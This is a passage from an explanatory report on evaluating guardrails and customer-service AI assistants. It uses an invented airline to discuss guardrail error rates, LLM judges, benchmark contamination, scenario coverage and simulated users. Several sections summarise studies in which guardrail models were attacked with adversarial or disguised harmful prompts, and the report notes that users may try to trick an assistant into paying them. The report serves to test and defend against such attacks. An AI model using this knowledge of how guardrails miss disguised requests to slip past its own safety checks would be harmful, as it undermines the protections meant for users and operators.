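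The table also shows that a score of 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance of a violation. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier research in which guardrail models were overconfident, and more so when they faced attacks or replies from unfamiliar models. The airline should therefore estimate the chance of a violation at each score from its own conversations, and do so again when the traffic changes.

### What accuracy and F1 hide

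Developers often summarise a guardrail's performance in one number, which can hide the trade-off between missed violations and wrongful blocks. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is especially misleading when violations are rare. With no guardrail, the airline would be counted as right on 99.9% of conversations. Its guardrail is right on 99.0%, so by this measure it is worse than having no guardrail.

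F1 combines precision with recall, which is the share of violations that the guardrail catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 gives a missed violation and a wrongful block equal weight, though the airline puts the cost of one at 160 times that of the other. F1 also changes with the mix of cases. On the first trial's test set, a threshold of 0.5 has the highest F1, at 0.90. In a month of real traffic, 0.8 has the highest F1, but it would cost the airline about $45,000 a month more than 0.5. F1 is meaningless on a test set with no violations. On one such set in *CourtGuard*, several guardrails have an accuracy of 100% and an F1 of zero.

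Similar F1 scores can also hide opposite faults. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 guardrail models. On one task, Google's ShieldGemma-9B had an F1 score of 59.0% and WildGuard, from the research institute Ai2, had 59.6%. According to the paper's error analysis, ShieldGemma tended to block safe text, while WildGuard tended to let unsafe text through. A company choosing between them needs both error rates, which F1 does not provide.

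### When a language model does the labelling

Labelling by hand is slow, so developers often give the job to a judge. The judge makes both kinds of mistake too, so the airline has to measure them against human labels before relying on the judge's verdicts. The human-labelled conversations should come from the airline's own assistant and exclude any that developers used to write the judge's instructions.

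A judge that seems accurate can still make a measurement badly wrong. Suppose the airline uses one to label 100,000 past conversations, of which 100 contain violations. The judge correctly flags 90 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, or 999 conversations. Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged conversations contain violations.

The airline then tests its guardrail against these labels. If the guardrail's mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, it blocks 81 of the 90 real violations and about 10 of the 999 conversations the judge wrongly flagged, so its miss rate appears to be 92%. If it wrongly blocks the same 999 conversations, its miss rate appears to be under 1%. The true miss rate is 10% in both cases. The mistakes could well overlap when the judge and the guardrail are built on the same model, and this is the more dangerous case because it makes the guardrail look excellent.

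The obvious remedy is for people to check everything the judge flags, which means reading 1,089 conversations instead of 100,000. They should also read a random sample of the rest, though a small sample is unlikely to contain any of the ten violations the judge missed.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* shows that judges can perform poorly on difficult material. The researchers attacked four language models with several methods and used one judge to select replies that seemed harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these and found only 1,437 harmful. Four other judges, tested on a balanced selection, did little better than chance. Combining them did not solve the problem, because they were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong.

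These results probably exaggerate how badly judges do in ordinary use. Every reply in the sample had already triggered one judge, so there were few easy cases, such as plain refusals. For the same reason, the study cannot show how many harmful replies the judges miss. Comparing an answer with a fare page is also a different task from recognising a harmful reply produced under attack. But the study shows that judges that agree well with people on ordinary text may not do so on unusual text, where guardrails most need testing.

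One suggested correction is to multiply an attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision. In one comparison, the attack that had seemed most successful became the least successful after this correction. It removes false alarms from the total but doesn't account for violations the judge missed.

### Testing guardrails on new prompts

Most companies will choose an existing guardrail model and want to compare published scores. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten models that anyone can download. Most of the prompts came from public test sets, but Young wrote 145 new ones, many of which presented a harmful request as business or research. The best model overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of the public prompts and 33.8% of the new ones.

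That drop of 57.2 percentage points applies to one model and measures accuracy, which depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guardrail that let everything through would therefore score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones.

The totals in the paper allow a rough correction. Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the public attacks and about a third of the new ones, so it really did get much worse. The larger version of Meta's Llama Guard 3 also lost 26 points of accuracy, but it caught roughly a fifth of the attacks in both sets. Its apparent decline comes mainly from the different mix. (These are estimates, partly because the prompt counts that Young lists add up to 100 more than the stated total.)

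Young recommends considering the models whose accuracy fell least. Two models lost less than ten points, but both did not pass about 35% of the harmless prompts. This fault hardly lowers a model's score on the new set, since a guardrail that blocked everything would score 93%. An airline that followed the recommendation could refuse harmless requests from a large share of its passengers.

Young also found that two of the models, in 11% to 14% of their responses, answered the prompt instead of classifying it. Neither error rate measures this failure, so a test should count such responses separately. The application also needs a rule for cases where the guardrail returns no verdict.

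### Why a public score may not carry over

Qwen3Guard may have done well on the public prompts because they were in its training data, a problem known as contamination. Young acknowledges that the study cannot prove this. The new prompts were also a different kind of attack, written by someone who expected them to work.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a model was trained on the test cases used to evaluate it. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tried three methods of detecting such contamination on 25 language models. One gave false alarms when the texts it compared came from different kinds of sources, another needed more data than most test sets contain, and the third indicated only roughly where the training data came from. The paper concludes that these methods cannot yet replace knowing what went into the training data. A company that writes its own test cases and keeps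 them private avoids most of the problem.

A public score can also mislead when no test item has leaked into the training data. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, trained a guardrail on data from four public collections that are also among their eight test benchmarks. Even if the individual prompts differ, the test data share the style and labelling rules of the training data. A guardrail's score can also vary widely between benchmarks. In the same paper, Llama Guard 3 has an F1 of 99% on one set of prompts and 53% on ToxicChat, which consists of real conversations.

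The policy behind the labels matters too. Suleymanov and colleagues found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard correctly classified 92% of responses that people had labelled under the same policy the model received, compared with 57% on BeaverTails before the corrections. The responses also differed, so policy explains only part of the gap. No public set is labelled under the airline's fare rules.

Scores also vary with the point at which the guardrail runs. Wu and colleagues tested their 18 models on users' prompts, on the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and on final answers. The average F1 was 76% for prompts, 66% for reasoning and 71% for answers. The airline's most serious errors are in the assistant's replies, so the airline can learn little from a good score on passengers' messages. Wu and colleagues took most of their labels from a majority vote of three language models,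 so mistakes those models share could affect all the scores.

Local language causes both missed violations and wrongful blocks. Nearly all the models in *TRACE* did better in Chinese than in English, but a model that does well in Chinese can still misjudge prompts specific to Taiwan. On the 665 prompts that Chu and colleagues held back for testing, Llama Guard 3 missed 58 of the 133 unsafe ones. About 69% of the missed prompts were written in a local forum style that phrases insults as innocent questions. Qwen3Guard's strict setting wrongly blocked 21 of the 532 safe prompts, 18 of them about politics. One asked for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president, which is an ordinary request in Taiwan.

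Chu and colleagues then trained Llama Guard 3 on Taiwanese examples. The resulting model, TWGuard, missed 8 of the unsafe prompts and wrongly blocked one safe prompt. The test favoured TWGuard because its training examples came from the same pool. Its F1 was 0.97 on this test but 0.65 on ToxicChat. Its precision was 99% partly because a fifth of the test prompts were unsafe. If only one prompt in 1,000 were a violation, as at the airline, and the error rates stayed the same, only about a third of its blocks would be correct.

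*CorrectGuard* (2026) notes that guardrail performance can vary with the data, the type of attack and the application, which makes benchmark results a limited guide to live use. Published studies even disagree about which mistakes a given model tends to make. ShieldGemma blocked too much in *TRACE*, but Young found that the 9B version allowed 96% of harmless prompts and missed about two-thirds of harmful ones. The instructions that testers put around each message may partly explain the disagreement. When Young tried seven versions of those instructions on a smaller ShieldGemma model, its accuracy ranged from 49% to 69%.

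Public scores can help the airline draw up a shortlist. It then has to run each candidate on its own development conversations, with the instructions and threshold it would use in the product, and test the best one once on the conversations it held back. It should also report results separately for each language and hazard. A guardrail that misses 6 of 160 violations in English and 14 of 40 in Spanish has an overall miss rate of 10%, but it misses 35% of the violations in Spanish.

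## Covering the situations the application will meet

The invented airline's guardrail misses 10% of the violations in its test set, but that figure holds only for the kinds of conversation the test set contains. If the payment system worked normally in every test, the tests don't show what happens when that system is slow. Coverage measures how much of a defined set of situations the tests have exercised, so the usefulness of a coverage figure depends on how well that set is defined.

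### Scenarios with parameters

Vehicle developers start with a scenario, such as "another car cuts in ahead", and list the features that can vary, called parameters, such as the other car's speed and the curve of the road. Choosing a value for each parameter gives a concrete test to run in a simulator. Speed can take any value within a range, so there are infinitely many possible tests, and developers have to run some and infer the results of the rest.

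A common method is to divide each parameter's range into bins and assume that all tests in a bin would end the same way. This works for two parameters, but five parameters with 30 bins each give 24.3 million combinations. *Towards scalable coverage-based testing of autonomous vehicles* (Tu, Suo and colleagues, 2023) replaces the bins with a statistical model. The method, developed at the self-driving company Waabi, estimates for each point in the parameter space the probability that the car would pass. It labels a point safe if a pass is likely enough, unsafe if a failure is likely enough, and unknown otherwise. It then picks the next test from places where the model's estimate is uncertain or at the boundary between passing and failing, and updates the model with the result.

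Tu and colleagues compared this with pairwise testing, in which every pair of parameter values appears in at least one test. They used ten scenarios with five parameters each, and ran 1,000 tests per scenario:

| Method | Share of the space labelled safe or unsafe | Share of failures identified | Share of "safe" labels that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise testing | 92% | 24% | 18% |
| Waabi's method | 94% | 59% | 6% |

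Engineers designed pairwise testing to trigger failures rather than to map them, so the comparison is a little unfair to it. Even so, the coverage figures in the first column can mislead when reported alone, since both methods covered over 90% of the space and one of them missed three-quarters of the failures.

Waabi's method also relies on similar tests having similar results. A car that brakes in time at 40 miles an hour will usually do so at 39. A small change in wording is more likely to change the result. For example, adding "home" to the end of "you must request the bereavement fare before you travel" turns a correct statement into a violation. Passing one language test is therefore weaker evidence that the application would pass similar ones.

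*Scenario Coverage* (Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh, 2026) presents coverage as a way to validate the operating domain of Nuro, which develops self-driving software. It shows a synthetic scene that software generated from a written description to fill a gap in coverage. Nuro also has a closed track in Las Vegas for situations too rare or dangerous to wait for on public roads, such as a pedestrian stepping out of a hidden spot at night. In November 2026 it began testing robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area with nobody in the driver's seat (GeekRadar, *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty*, 2026). Public rides should start in early 2027, so it is too soon to tell how well the scenarios match what the cars will meet.

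### The four areas of ISO 21448

A car can be dangerous with nothing broken, for example because its software fails to recognise an unusual road sign. ISO 21448 deals with hazards of this kind, including those that come from machine learning. The standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The airline could sort its conversations the same way:

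| Area | Airline example |
|---|---|
| 1. Known, not hazardous | A passenger asks about baggage in English and gets the right answer |
| 2. Known, hazardous | The payment system is slow, and the assistant pays a refund twice |
| 3. Unknown, hazardous | A passenger pastes in a travel agent's email with an outdated fare rule, and the assistant repeats the rule |
| 4. Unknown, not hazardous | A passenger writes in rhyme, and the assistant copes |

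The airline would not have thought of the examples for Areas 3 and 4 in advance. Discovering a hazard moves it from Area 3 to Area 2, and fixing it moves it to Area 1. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) explain in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that developers must evaluate the risk of the known scenarios directly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. They add that an area's size represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. One common mistake about refunds could cost the airline more than a hundred rare ones.

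ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse but excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use. That is a large omission for an assistant on a public website, where some users will try to trick it into paying them. The airline has to cover those attempts by red-teaming.

### Listing the airline's situations

The airline's staff choose five features that could affect how the assistant behaves:

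| Feature | Number of values | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Request type | 12 | Fare question, refund, baggage, seat change and eight others |
| Language | 5 | English, Spanish, Portuguese, French, Chinese |
| Customer situation | 4 | Nothing unusual, bereaved, stranded, ill |
| Conversation length | 3 | One message, two to five, six or more |
| Tool state | 3 | Working, slow, unavailable |

The assistant's operating domain includes only English and Spanish, but passengers will write in other languages too. The assistant should transfer these passengers to staff, and the tests should check that it does.

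The features give 12 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 2,160 combinations. Running one conversation for each is feasible, but one is rarely enough, because a language model's behaviour varies with the wording and from run to run. If a combination leads to a violation 10% of the time, a single test has a 90% chance of missing it. Thirty independent tests would trigger at least one violation about 96% of the time, but thirty for every combination would require running and judging 64,800 conversations.

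Pairwise testing reduces this number. The five features have 263 pairs of values, such as "refund" with "slow", and each test covers ten of them. Request type and language have the most values, which form 12 × 5 = 60 pairs. Each test can contain only one of these 60 pairs, so the airline needs at least 60 tests. If chosen carefully, those 60 tests also cover all the other pairs. At 30 conversations per test, the total is 1,800 conversations.

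Engineers call such a set of tests a covering array, and free tools can generate one. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several, including ACTS and PICT. *High-quality Conversational Systems* (2022) describes applying the idea to chatbots, with tests that combine natural variations in language, such as contractions and spelling mistakes.

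### What testing pairs catches and misses

Pairwise testing reliably reaches failures that depend on one or two of the listed values. The double refund needs a refund request and a slow payment system, and at least one of the 60 tests combines them. But that test exposes the failure only if the tester picks a refund below $200, since a larger one would go to staff. The amount is not on the list of features, so a tester could easily pick $430 and miss the failure.

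If a failure occurs only when three particular values combine, the 60 tests will include that combination only by chance. Suppose the assistant misquotes refund rules only in Spanish and only in conversations of six or more messages. One of the 60 tests covers refunds in Spanish, and it uses one of three conversation lengths, so there is about a one-in-three chance that it has six or more messages. Covering every set of three values would take at least 12 × 5 × 4 = 240 tests.

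In *M³-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how much pairwise testing misses in models that answer questions about images. They damaged the images in five ways, such as blurring, and the questions in five ways, such as adding typing errors, each at four strengths. This gave 400 combinations for every question. They ran all of them, so they could check which failures a smaller set of tests would have found.

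For two of Alibaba's Qwen models, over a quarter of the questions that survived each kind of damage alone failed under at least one combination. Pairwise sets of 25 tests found 53% and 57% of these vulnerable questions, compared with about 44% for random selection and 65% and 68% for starting with the strongest damage. Starting with combinations that had often caused failures before worked best, finding 80% to 81% whether those failures came from the same model or from others.

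These models were small, and handling a blurred photograph is very different from applying a fare rule. But the results suggest that pairwise testing is a reasonable start for a team with no record of past failures, and that those failures are a better guide once it has one. When the airline replaces its model, it should first test the combinations that made the old one fail.

The pass rate on a covering array also poorly predicts the pass rate in live use. Each language gets 12 of the airline's 60 tests, even if only one passenger in a hundred writes in Chinese. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* makes the same objection to combinatorial tests of AI systems. The airline can use the 60 combinations to look for failures, but it needs a representative sample of conversations to estimate how often failures happen.

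### Testing both sides of a rule

A list of features gives broad coverage, but many errors depend on the exact terms of a rule. *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) generates tests for each side of a rule's boundary. In one example, an airline agent's policy requires all flights in a reservation to have the same cabin class. For a passenger with two business-class flights, a good set of tests includes a request to move both to economy, which the policy allows, and a request to move only the first, which it forbids.

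One testing tool first chats with the agent and collects statements about its rules from the replies. It then combines each statement with an instruction for changing a test, such as "omit one required input". In one experiment, 126 statements and 91 instructions made 11,466 pairs, but a run could try only 400 of them. The tool therefore prioritises statements unlike those it has already tested, and uses each result to adjust which instructions it prioritises.

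Lin and colleagues planted eight policy faults in the airline agent and eight in a retail agent. Their tests caught all eight airline faults and four of the retail faults. An earlier method, AgentEval, caught five and two respectively, but it used fewer than a third as many tests, which may explain part of the difference. The generated tests also need checking, since between 63% and 83% of them, depending on the agent, were valid tests of behaviour defined by the agent's instructions, tools or documents.

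Outsiders can use the method without seeing the policy. The invented airline can start from its own policy instead of learning the rules from the agent's replies, because a rule that the agent no longer applies may never appear in those replies.

### Comparing the tests with real traffic

The airline can also check its list against what passengers actually write. Software groups past conversations with similar meanings into clusters. Staff then place the test cases in the same clusters and look for clusters with no tests.

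The robotaxi company Zoox applies this idea to recorded drives. *Foundation Models for Rapid Autonomy Validation* (Farid, Schleede and colleagues, 2024) describes one cluster of left turns blocked by a pedestrian or cyclist, and another of manoeuvres around double-parked vehicles. A model predicts how likely each scenario is to end in a simulated collision. The method runs the difficult scenarios more often, but tracks how common each cluster is so that this does not distort the final collision rate.

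Before launch, the airline has no conversations with the assistant, so it uses 50,000 old chats between passengers and staff. Suppose these chats form 200 clusters, and 180 of them (90%) contain at least one test. The 20 untested clusters hold 2,000 chats, so the tested clusters account for 96% of all chats. Staff read some chats from each untested cluster and find that in one, which has 150 chats, passengers have pasted in emails from travel agents.

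None of the five features describes pasted text, so a test set could have included all 2,160 combinations and still missed this situation. Staff add a sixth feature, whether the passenger has pasted text from elsewhere. This doubles the number of combinations to 4,320, but 60 tests can still cover every pair.

Coverage by cluster depends on how finely the software divides the traffic, since almost any test set covers ten broad clusters and hardly any covers 5,000 narrow ones. Clusters also tend to follow topics, so "before you travel" and "before you travel home" would probably land in the same cluster, and a test of one would make the other look covered. Passengers may also write differently to a machine than to a person, so the airline should repeat the exercise with live conversations after release.

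### Why code coverage says little about a neural network

Aviation has a much more exact notion of coverage. Under DO-178C, the main standard for software in aircraft, developers measure which parts of the program their tests have run. For the most critical software they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, a criterion known as modified condition/decision coverage. The airline's refund rule blocks a payment if it is above $200 and no staff member has approved it. Three tests meet the criterion:

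- $250 without approval: blocked.
- $150 without approval: paid.
- $250 with approval: paid.

The first two tests differ only in the amount, and the first and third differ only in the approval. If the developers had left out the approval condition, the third test would fail. Changing one condition at a time is a good way to test the refund limit, which is ordinary code.

Developers learn almost nothing about a language model by measuring how much of its code their tests run. The model is a neural network that performs largely the same calculations on every message, so even "hello" runs nearly all of its code. Whether an answer is right or wrong depends on the numbers passing through that code, which in turn depend on billions of values the model learned in training.

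Researchers have tried to repair the idea by measuring neuron coverage, the share of a network's internal units that a test set activates. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tried several versions of this measure on language models. By the loosest version, ordinary test data had already activated 100% of the units in one model, BERT, so further tests could not raise its coverage. They then compared the effect of adding inputs designed to make the models fail with that of adding inputs containing harmless noise. The inputs designed to cause failures raised coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more than the noisy ones did.

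The measures were better at recognising variety, correctly ranking a varied test set above repetitive ones in 26 of 33 configurations. That could help a team notice that its 1,000 tests are 50 tests reworded, although clustering the conversations would probably reveal this too, without access to the model's internals. The models in the study, which included Llama 2, are also much older and smaller than those in current products.

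### Surprises that nobody listed

All these methods except clustering start from something people wrote down. Koopman and Fratrik, who compiled a long list of factors to consider when validating self-driving cars, warn that any such list is unlikely to be complete. The application's traffic can reveal what is missing, as it did with the pasted emails.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has a further argument that makes this reply less comforting. Surprises may have a heavy tail, meaning that there are a great many kinds, each very rare, which together happen often. A company could then fix every surprise it meets and hardly reduce the number still to come. Suppose 100 of the airline's million monthly conversations involve a situation that nobody foresaw. Two very different things could lie behind that number:

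- There are 10 kinds of surprise, and each occurs about 10 times a month. Staff see practically all of them in the first month. Once they have fixed them, the surprises stop.
- There are 10,000 kinds, and each has a 1% chance of occurring in a given month. Staff fix the 100 or so they see, and the next month brings 99 more. After a year of fixing everything, there are still about 89 a month.

Traffic data can at least help the airline tell which case it is in. A rule that the statistician I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's estimates the chance that the next conversation will bring a new kind of surprise:

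chance of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of conversations

In the first case, almost no kind appears only once in a month, so the estimate is close to zero. In the second, about 99 kinds do, so the rule correctly predicts about 99 new surprises in the next million conversations. But the rule works only if staff notice the surprises, and they can easily overlook a wrong answer that sounds plausible.

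If the tail of rare situations is heavy, more tests will not cover all of it, so the application needs a safe response to situations that nobody tested. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that a vehicle should respond acceptably when an unforeseen event suddenly forces it out of its operating domain. Similarly, the airline's assistant could transfer a passenger to staff whenever a conversation is unlike any cluster in the tests.

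Transferring the most unusual 1% of conversations would cost $50,000 a month in staff time, at $5 each. To cover that cost at $800 per violation, the transfers would have to prevent at least 63 violations a month that the guardrail would otherwise miss. That is unlikely, because there are only 100 surprises a month and many of them are harmless. Transferring the most unusual 0.1% would cost $5,000 a month, and preventing seven such violations would cover it.

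## Testing with simulated users and simulated tools

The invented airline plans to test 60 combinations of circumstances, with 30 conversations for each. Staff could write the 1,800 opening messages in advance, but not the rest of each conversation, because each passenger's next message depends on the assistant's reply. Developers therefore often have a second language model play the user.

### How a simulated conversation runs

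Suppose one test combines a refund request with a bereaved passenger and a working payment system. It runs like this:

1. A developer writes a scenario. In τ²-bench, a public set of customer-service tests, a scenario contains the reason for the call, instructions on how to behave, and what the customer does and does not know, according to *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026). Here the passenger wants the bereavement discount and knows her booking number, but does not know that she had to ask before travelling.
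2. The test software adds a persona, such as a tired person typing on a phone, and gives both to the model that plays the passenger.
3. The simulated passenger writes a message, the application replies with its guardrails switched on, and the two continue for several turns.
4. When the assistant uses a tool, such as the refund system, a simulated tool returns an invented result, so no money moves.
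5. The conversation ends when the passenger gets what she wants, when she clearly can't get it, or when it reaches a maximum length.
6. A judge labels the conversation under the airline's policy. Staff compare the labels with the guardrail's decisions to find missed violations and wrongful blocks.

Governments use the method too. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) tested whether agents would leak data during 12 ordinary tasks, some in customer support, when nobody was attacking them. Each institute built its own software, used models to simulate the users, and ran the same scenarios.

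### Snowglobe and the Nubank study

Guardrails AI sells this kind of simulation as Snowglobe, which it modelled on simulators for self-driving cars. According to Guardrails AI, most teams test their agents on 50 to 100 hand-picked examples, while its customers generate tens of thousands of simulated conversations before launch. Snowglobe mainly simulates ordinary users, not attackers. Changi Airport Group used it to look for invented facts and toxic replies, according to AI Engineer's *Snowglobe*. Most of these claims come from the vendor, and generating more conversations does not make the conversations realistic.

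Better evidence comes from Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*, who tested Snowglobe at Nubank, a digital bank with many customers in Brazil. Two of the 16 authors work for Guardrails AI and the others for Nubank. They took four versions of an assistant that handles card deliveries and compared 1,000 real conversations with 250 simulated ones for each version. They also tried a simpler simulator, a language model with a plain instruction to act as a customer. A judge checked every conversation for five kinds of failure, and these are the average failure rates:

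| Version | Real customers | Snowglobe | Simpler simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 33% | 45% |
| 2 | 44% | 56% | 43% |
| 3 | 36% | 34% | 38% |
| 4 | 30% | 30% | 46% |

Snowglobe correctly identified the best and worst versions, while the simpler simulator ranked the best one last. The correlation between Snowglobe's rates and the real ones was 0.74, but with only four versions, a correlation that high would arise by chance about one time in eight. Snowglobe's rates could also be far from the real ones, as with version 2. Its simulated customers wrote far more than real customers, with a median of 111 words per conversation compared with 19.

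Nubank then used Snowglobe to develop a successor. For each change, developers stated what it should improve and how they would judge it, ran the old and new versions through the same simulation, and considered the change for a live test only if it met their criterion. In the live test, the share of customers who finished without asking for a human was 4.9 percentage points higher than with the old assistant. The new assistant was better, but no team built a successor without simulation, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from it. Simulation is still useful for its speed. Nubank generated 100 conversations in under ten minutes, and at that rate the airline's 1,800 would take less than three hours.

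### How simulated users differ from real ones

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) noted that few studies had directly compared simulated users with real ones, but several have done so since. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. They had 31 simulators do the same tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models as simulators, reaching up to 77.8%.

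Differences in how people and simulators wrote may explain this. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from OpenAI's GPT-4o. People were polite in 15% of their messages, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. Simulators often gave names, order numbers and dates at the start, while people gave them gradually. Simulators also complained less when something went wrong. The participants were paid to play a role, so customers with their own money at stake might differ from simulators even more.

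Simulated users who are more cooperative than real ones can hide violations. Suppose the airline's assistant misstates the bereavement rule in 1% of conversations where the passenger says at the start that she has already flown, and in 5% of those where she mentions it later. If 70% of real passengers mention it late but only 10% of simulated ones do, the real violation rate in these conversations is 3.8%, while the simulated rate is 1.4%. Simulated users who are too polite can also make the false-block rate look too low, because a filter for abusive language is unlikely to block a passenger who says "please" but may block a real one who swears about a cancelled flight.

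The airline can count late mentions in its old chats and give its scenarios the same share, but this corrects only the habits it thinks to count. Better instructions may not be enough either. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to reflect their findings, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

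Simulated users can also both overstate and understate an agent's success within one study. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria do 18 retail tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o. On tasks where the agent succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded 39% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it always failed with simulated users, it succeeded 31% of the time. Part of the second gap is a statistical artefact, because the researchers sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs, and an agent that failed a task five times might well succeed on the sixth.

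The simulation was also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English, for whom simulated and real success rates differed by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 12 for speakers of Standard American English. Changing only the model that played the user moved the agent's success rate on the full set of retail tasks from 67% to 76%.

Weak simulators can make an agent look worse than it is. In *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), an agent succeeded in 61% of tasks with people, but in at most 40% with simulators based on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. One reason is that simulators lose track of their goals. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) describes a simulator that failed 137 of 500 workflows. In half of its errors, it lost track of its goal, for example by skipping a step or giving up on the first choice too early.

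A test can also appear to succeed when the simulated user has broken its instructions. *ARGUS* (2026) counts a test as a false positive if the agent reaches the right result only because the simulated user took a forbidden shortcut. The older simulators had false positive rates above 40%, even with the largest model tested. The airline should therefore have a judge check the simulated passenger as well as the assistant, and discard conversations that did not follow the scenario.

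### How they react to refusals and wrong answers

Testing a guardrail depends heavily on what users do after the application refuses a request or makes a mistake. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom bought something. Chen gave a simulator the start of a real conversation, had it write the customer's next message, and compared that message with the real one. Among customers who never bought, 25.1% of the real messages resisted the sale, but only 13.5% of the simulated ones did. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest mainly made it too reluctant when playing customers who did buy.

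If an airline's guardrail wrongly blocks a passenger, she may give up before an employee takes over. A simulated passenger is more likely to keep rephrasing the question until it gets an answer, so testing with simulated passengers understates the harm of wrongful blocks.

Simulated users may also correct mistakes that real users would believe. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compares how real and simulated users responded in real ChatGPT conversations after the assistant had either challenged or agreed with something the user said. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of the challenges and 8.2% of the agreements, while a simulator based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. The simulator's reaction depended much more on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant agreed with a user's false claim, the simulator objected 58%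 of the time, despite playing that user, compared with 12% for real users. Simulators based on two Claude models came closer to real users' sensitivity to being challenged. These figures are uncertain because language models did all the labelling.

Suppose the airline's assistant wrongly tells a passenger that she can claim within 90 days. A real passenger will probably believe it. A simulated passenger that knows the rule may object, and the assistant may then correct itself, so the error looks less harmful in the test than it would be in real use. Developers can cause this problem by giving the simulator too much information. The simpler simulator at Nubank, for example, received the product requirements and descriptions of the agent's tools. The airline should keep its fare rules out of the simulated passenger's instructions.

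Some simulators pass for human. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four people compared pairs of coding sessions and mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Judges in *PersonaForge* (2026) thought that 72% of the simulated sessions and 75% of the real ones came from people, though there were only 16 of each. But simulated passengers could write like real ones and still mention their travel dates earlier or give up less often. Zhou and colleagues recommend a more direct check, in which people do some of the same tasks, both easy and hard, and developers see whether the agents still rank in the same order.

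### Finding failures and estimating how often they happen

Vehicle engineers use simulators for three different tasks, which Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, define as follows:

- **Falsification** means finding any situation that makes the system break a safety requirement.
- **Most-likely failure analysis** means finding the failure with the highest probability in real traffic.
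- **Failure probability estimation** means working out how likely the system is to fail overall.

Finding a single failure is of limited use for a self-driving car in a city because some bizarre situation will always cause a crash, as Corso said in Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022). The same is probably true of a chatbot that accepts any text.

Search algorithms find failures faster if they can measure how close each test came to causing one. For a car, this measure can be the smallest distance to another vehicle. A conversation has no obvious equivalent. The airline could use its guardrail's score, but the guardrail gives low scores to the violations it misses, so the score would steer the search away from the violations the airline most needs to find.

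The other two tasks require a probability for each situation. Estimating the overall failure probability is also slow, because most simulated drives are uneventful. Importance sampling speeds it up by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur, then giving each resulting failure less weight:

estimated failure probability = (1 ÷ N) × Σ [p(xᵢ) ÷ q(xᵢ)] × fail(xᵢ)

Here N is the number of simulated drives, p(xᵢ) is the probability of situation xᵢ in real traffic, and q(xᵢ) is its probability in the simulation. The last term is 1 if the drive ends in failure and 0 otherwise.

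Suppose another car cuts in dangerously close on one drive in 1,000, and the self-driving car crashes in 2% of these cases and never otherwise. The crash probability is then 1 in 50,000 per drive, so 10,000 ordinary simulated drives would produce an average of 0.2 crashes. If engineers put a close cut-in into half of those drives, the 5,000 cut-ins would produce an average of 100 crashes. To correct for the added cut-ins, they weight each crash by 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002, which gives an estimate of 100 × 0.002 ÷ 10,000 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000. Ordinary simulation would need five million drives to produce as many crashes on average.

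The method can give a very inaccurate estimate if the simulation makes an important situation too rare. Suppose the engineers put a cut-in into 99.9% of the drives, and the car crashes in one of the few ordinary ones. That crash has a weight of 0.999 ÷ 0.001 = 999 and alone raises the estimate to about 10%. Corso and colleagues treat large weights as a sign of a poorly chosen simulation.

### Why nobody knows the probability of a conversation

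Engineers can estimate p for traffic from expert knowledge or from recordings, which show how often cars cut in and how closely. Such models have errors, but the quantities can be measured. The airline can do something similar for broad categories of conversation. Passengers pasted in a travel agent's email in 150 of 50,000 old chats, or 0.3%. If the assistant repeats an outdated rule in 2% of simulated conversations of this kind, the airline might expect violations in 0.3% × 2% = 0.006% of all conversations, or 60 a month.

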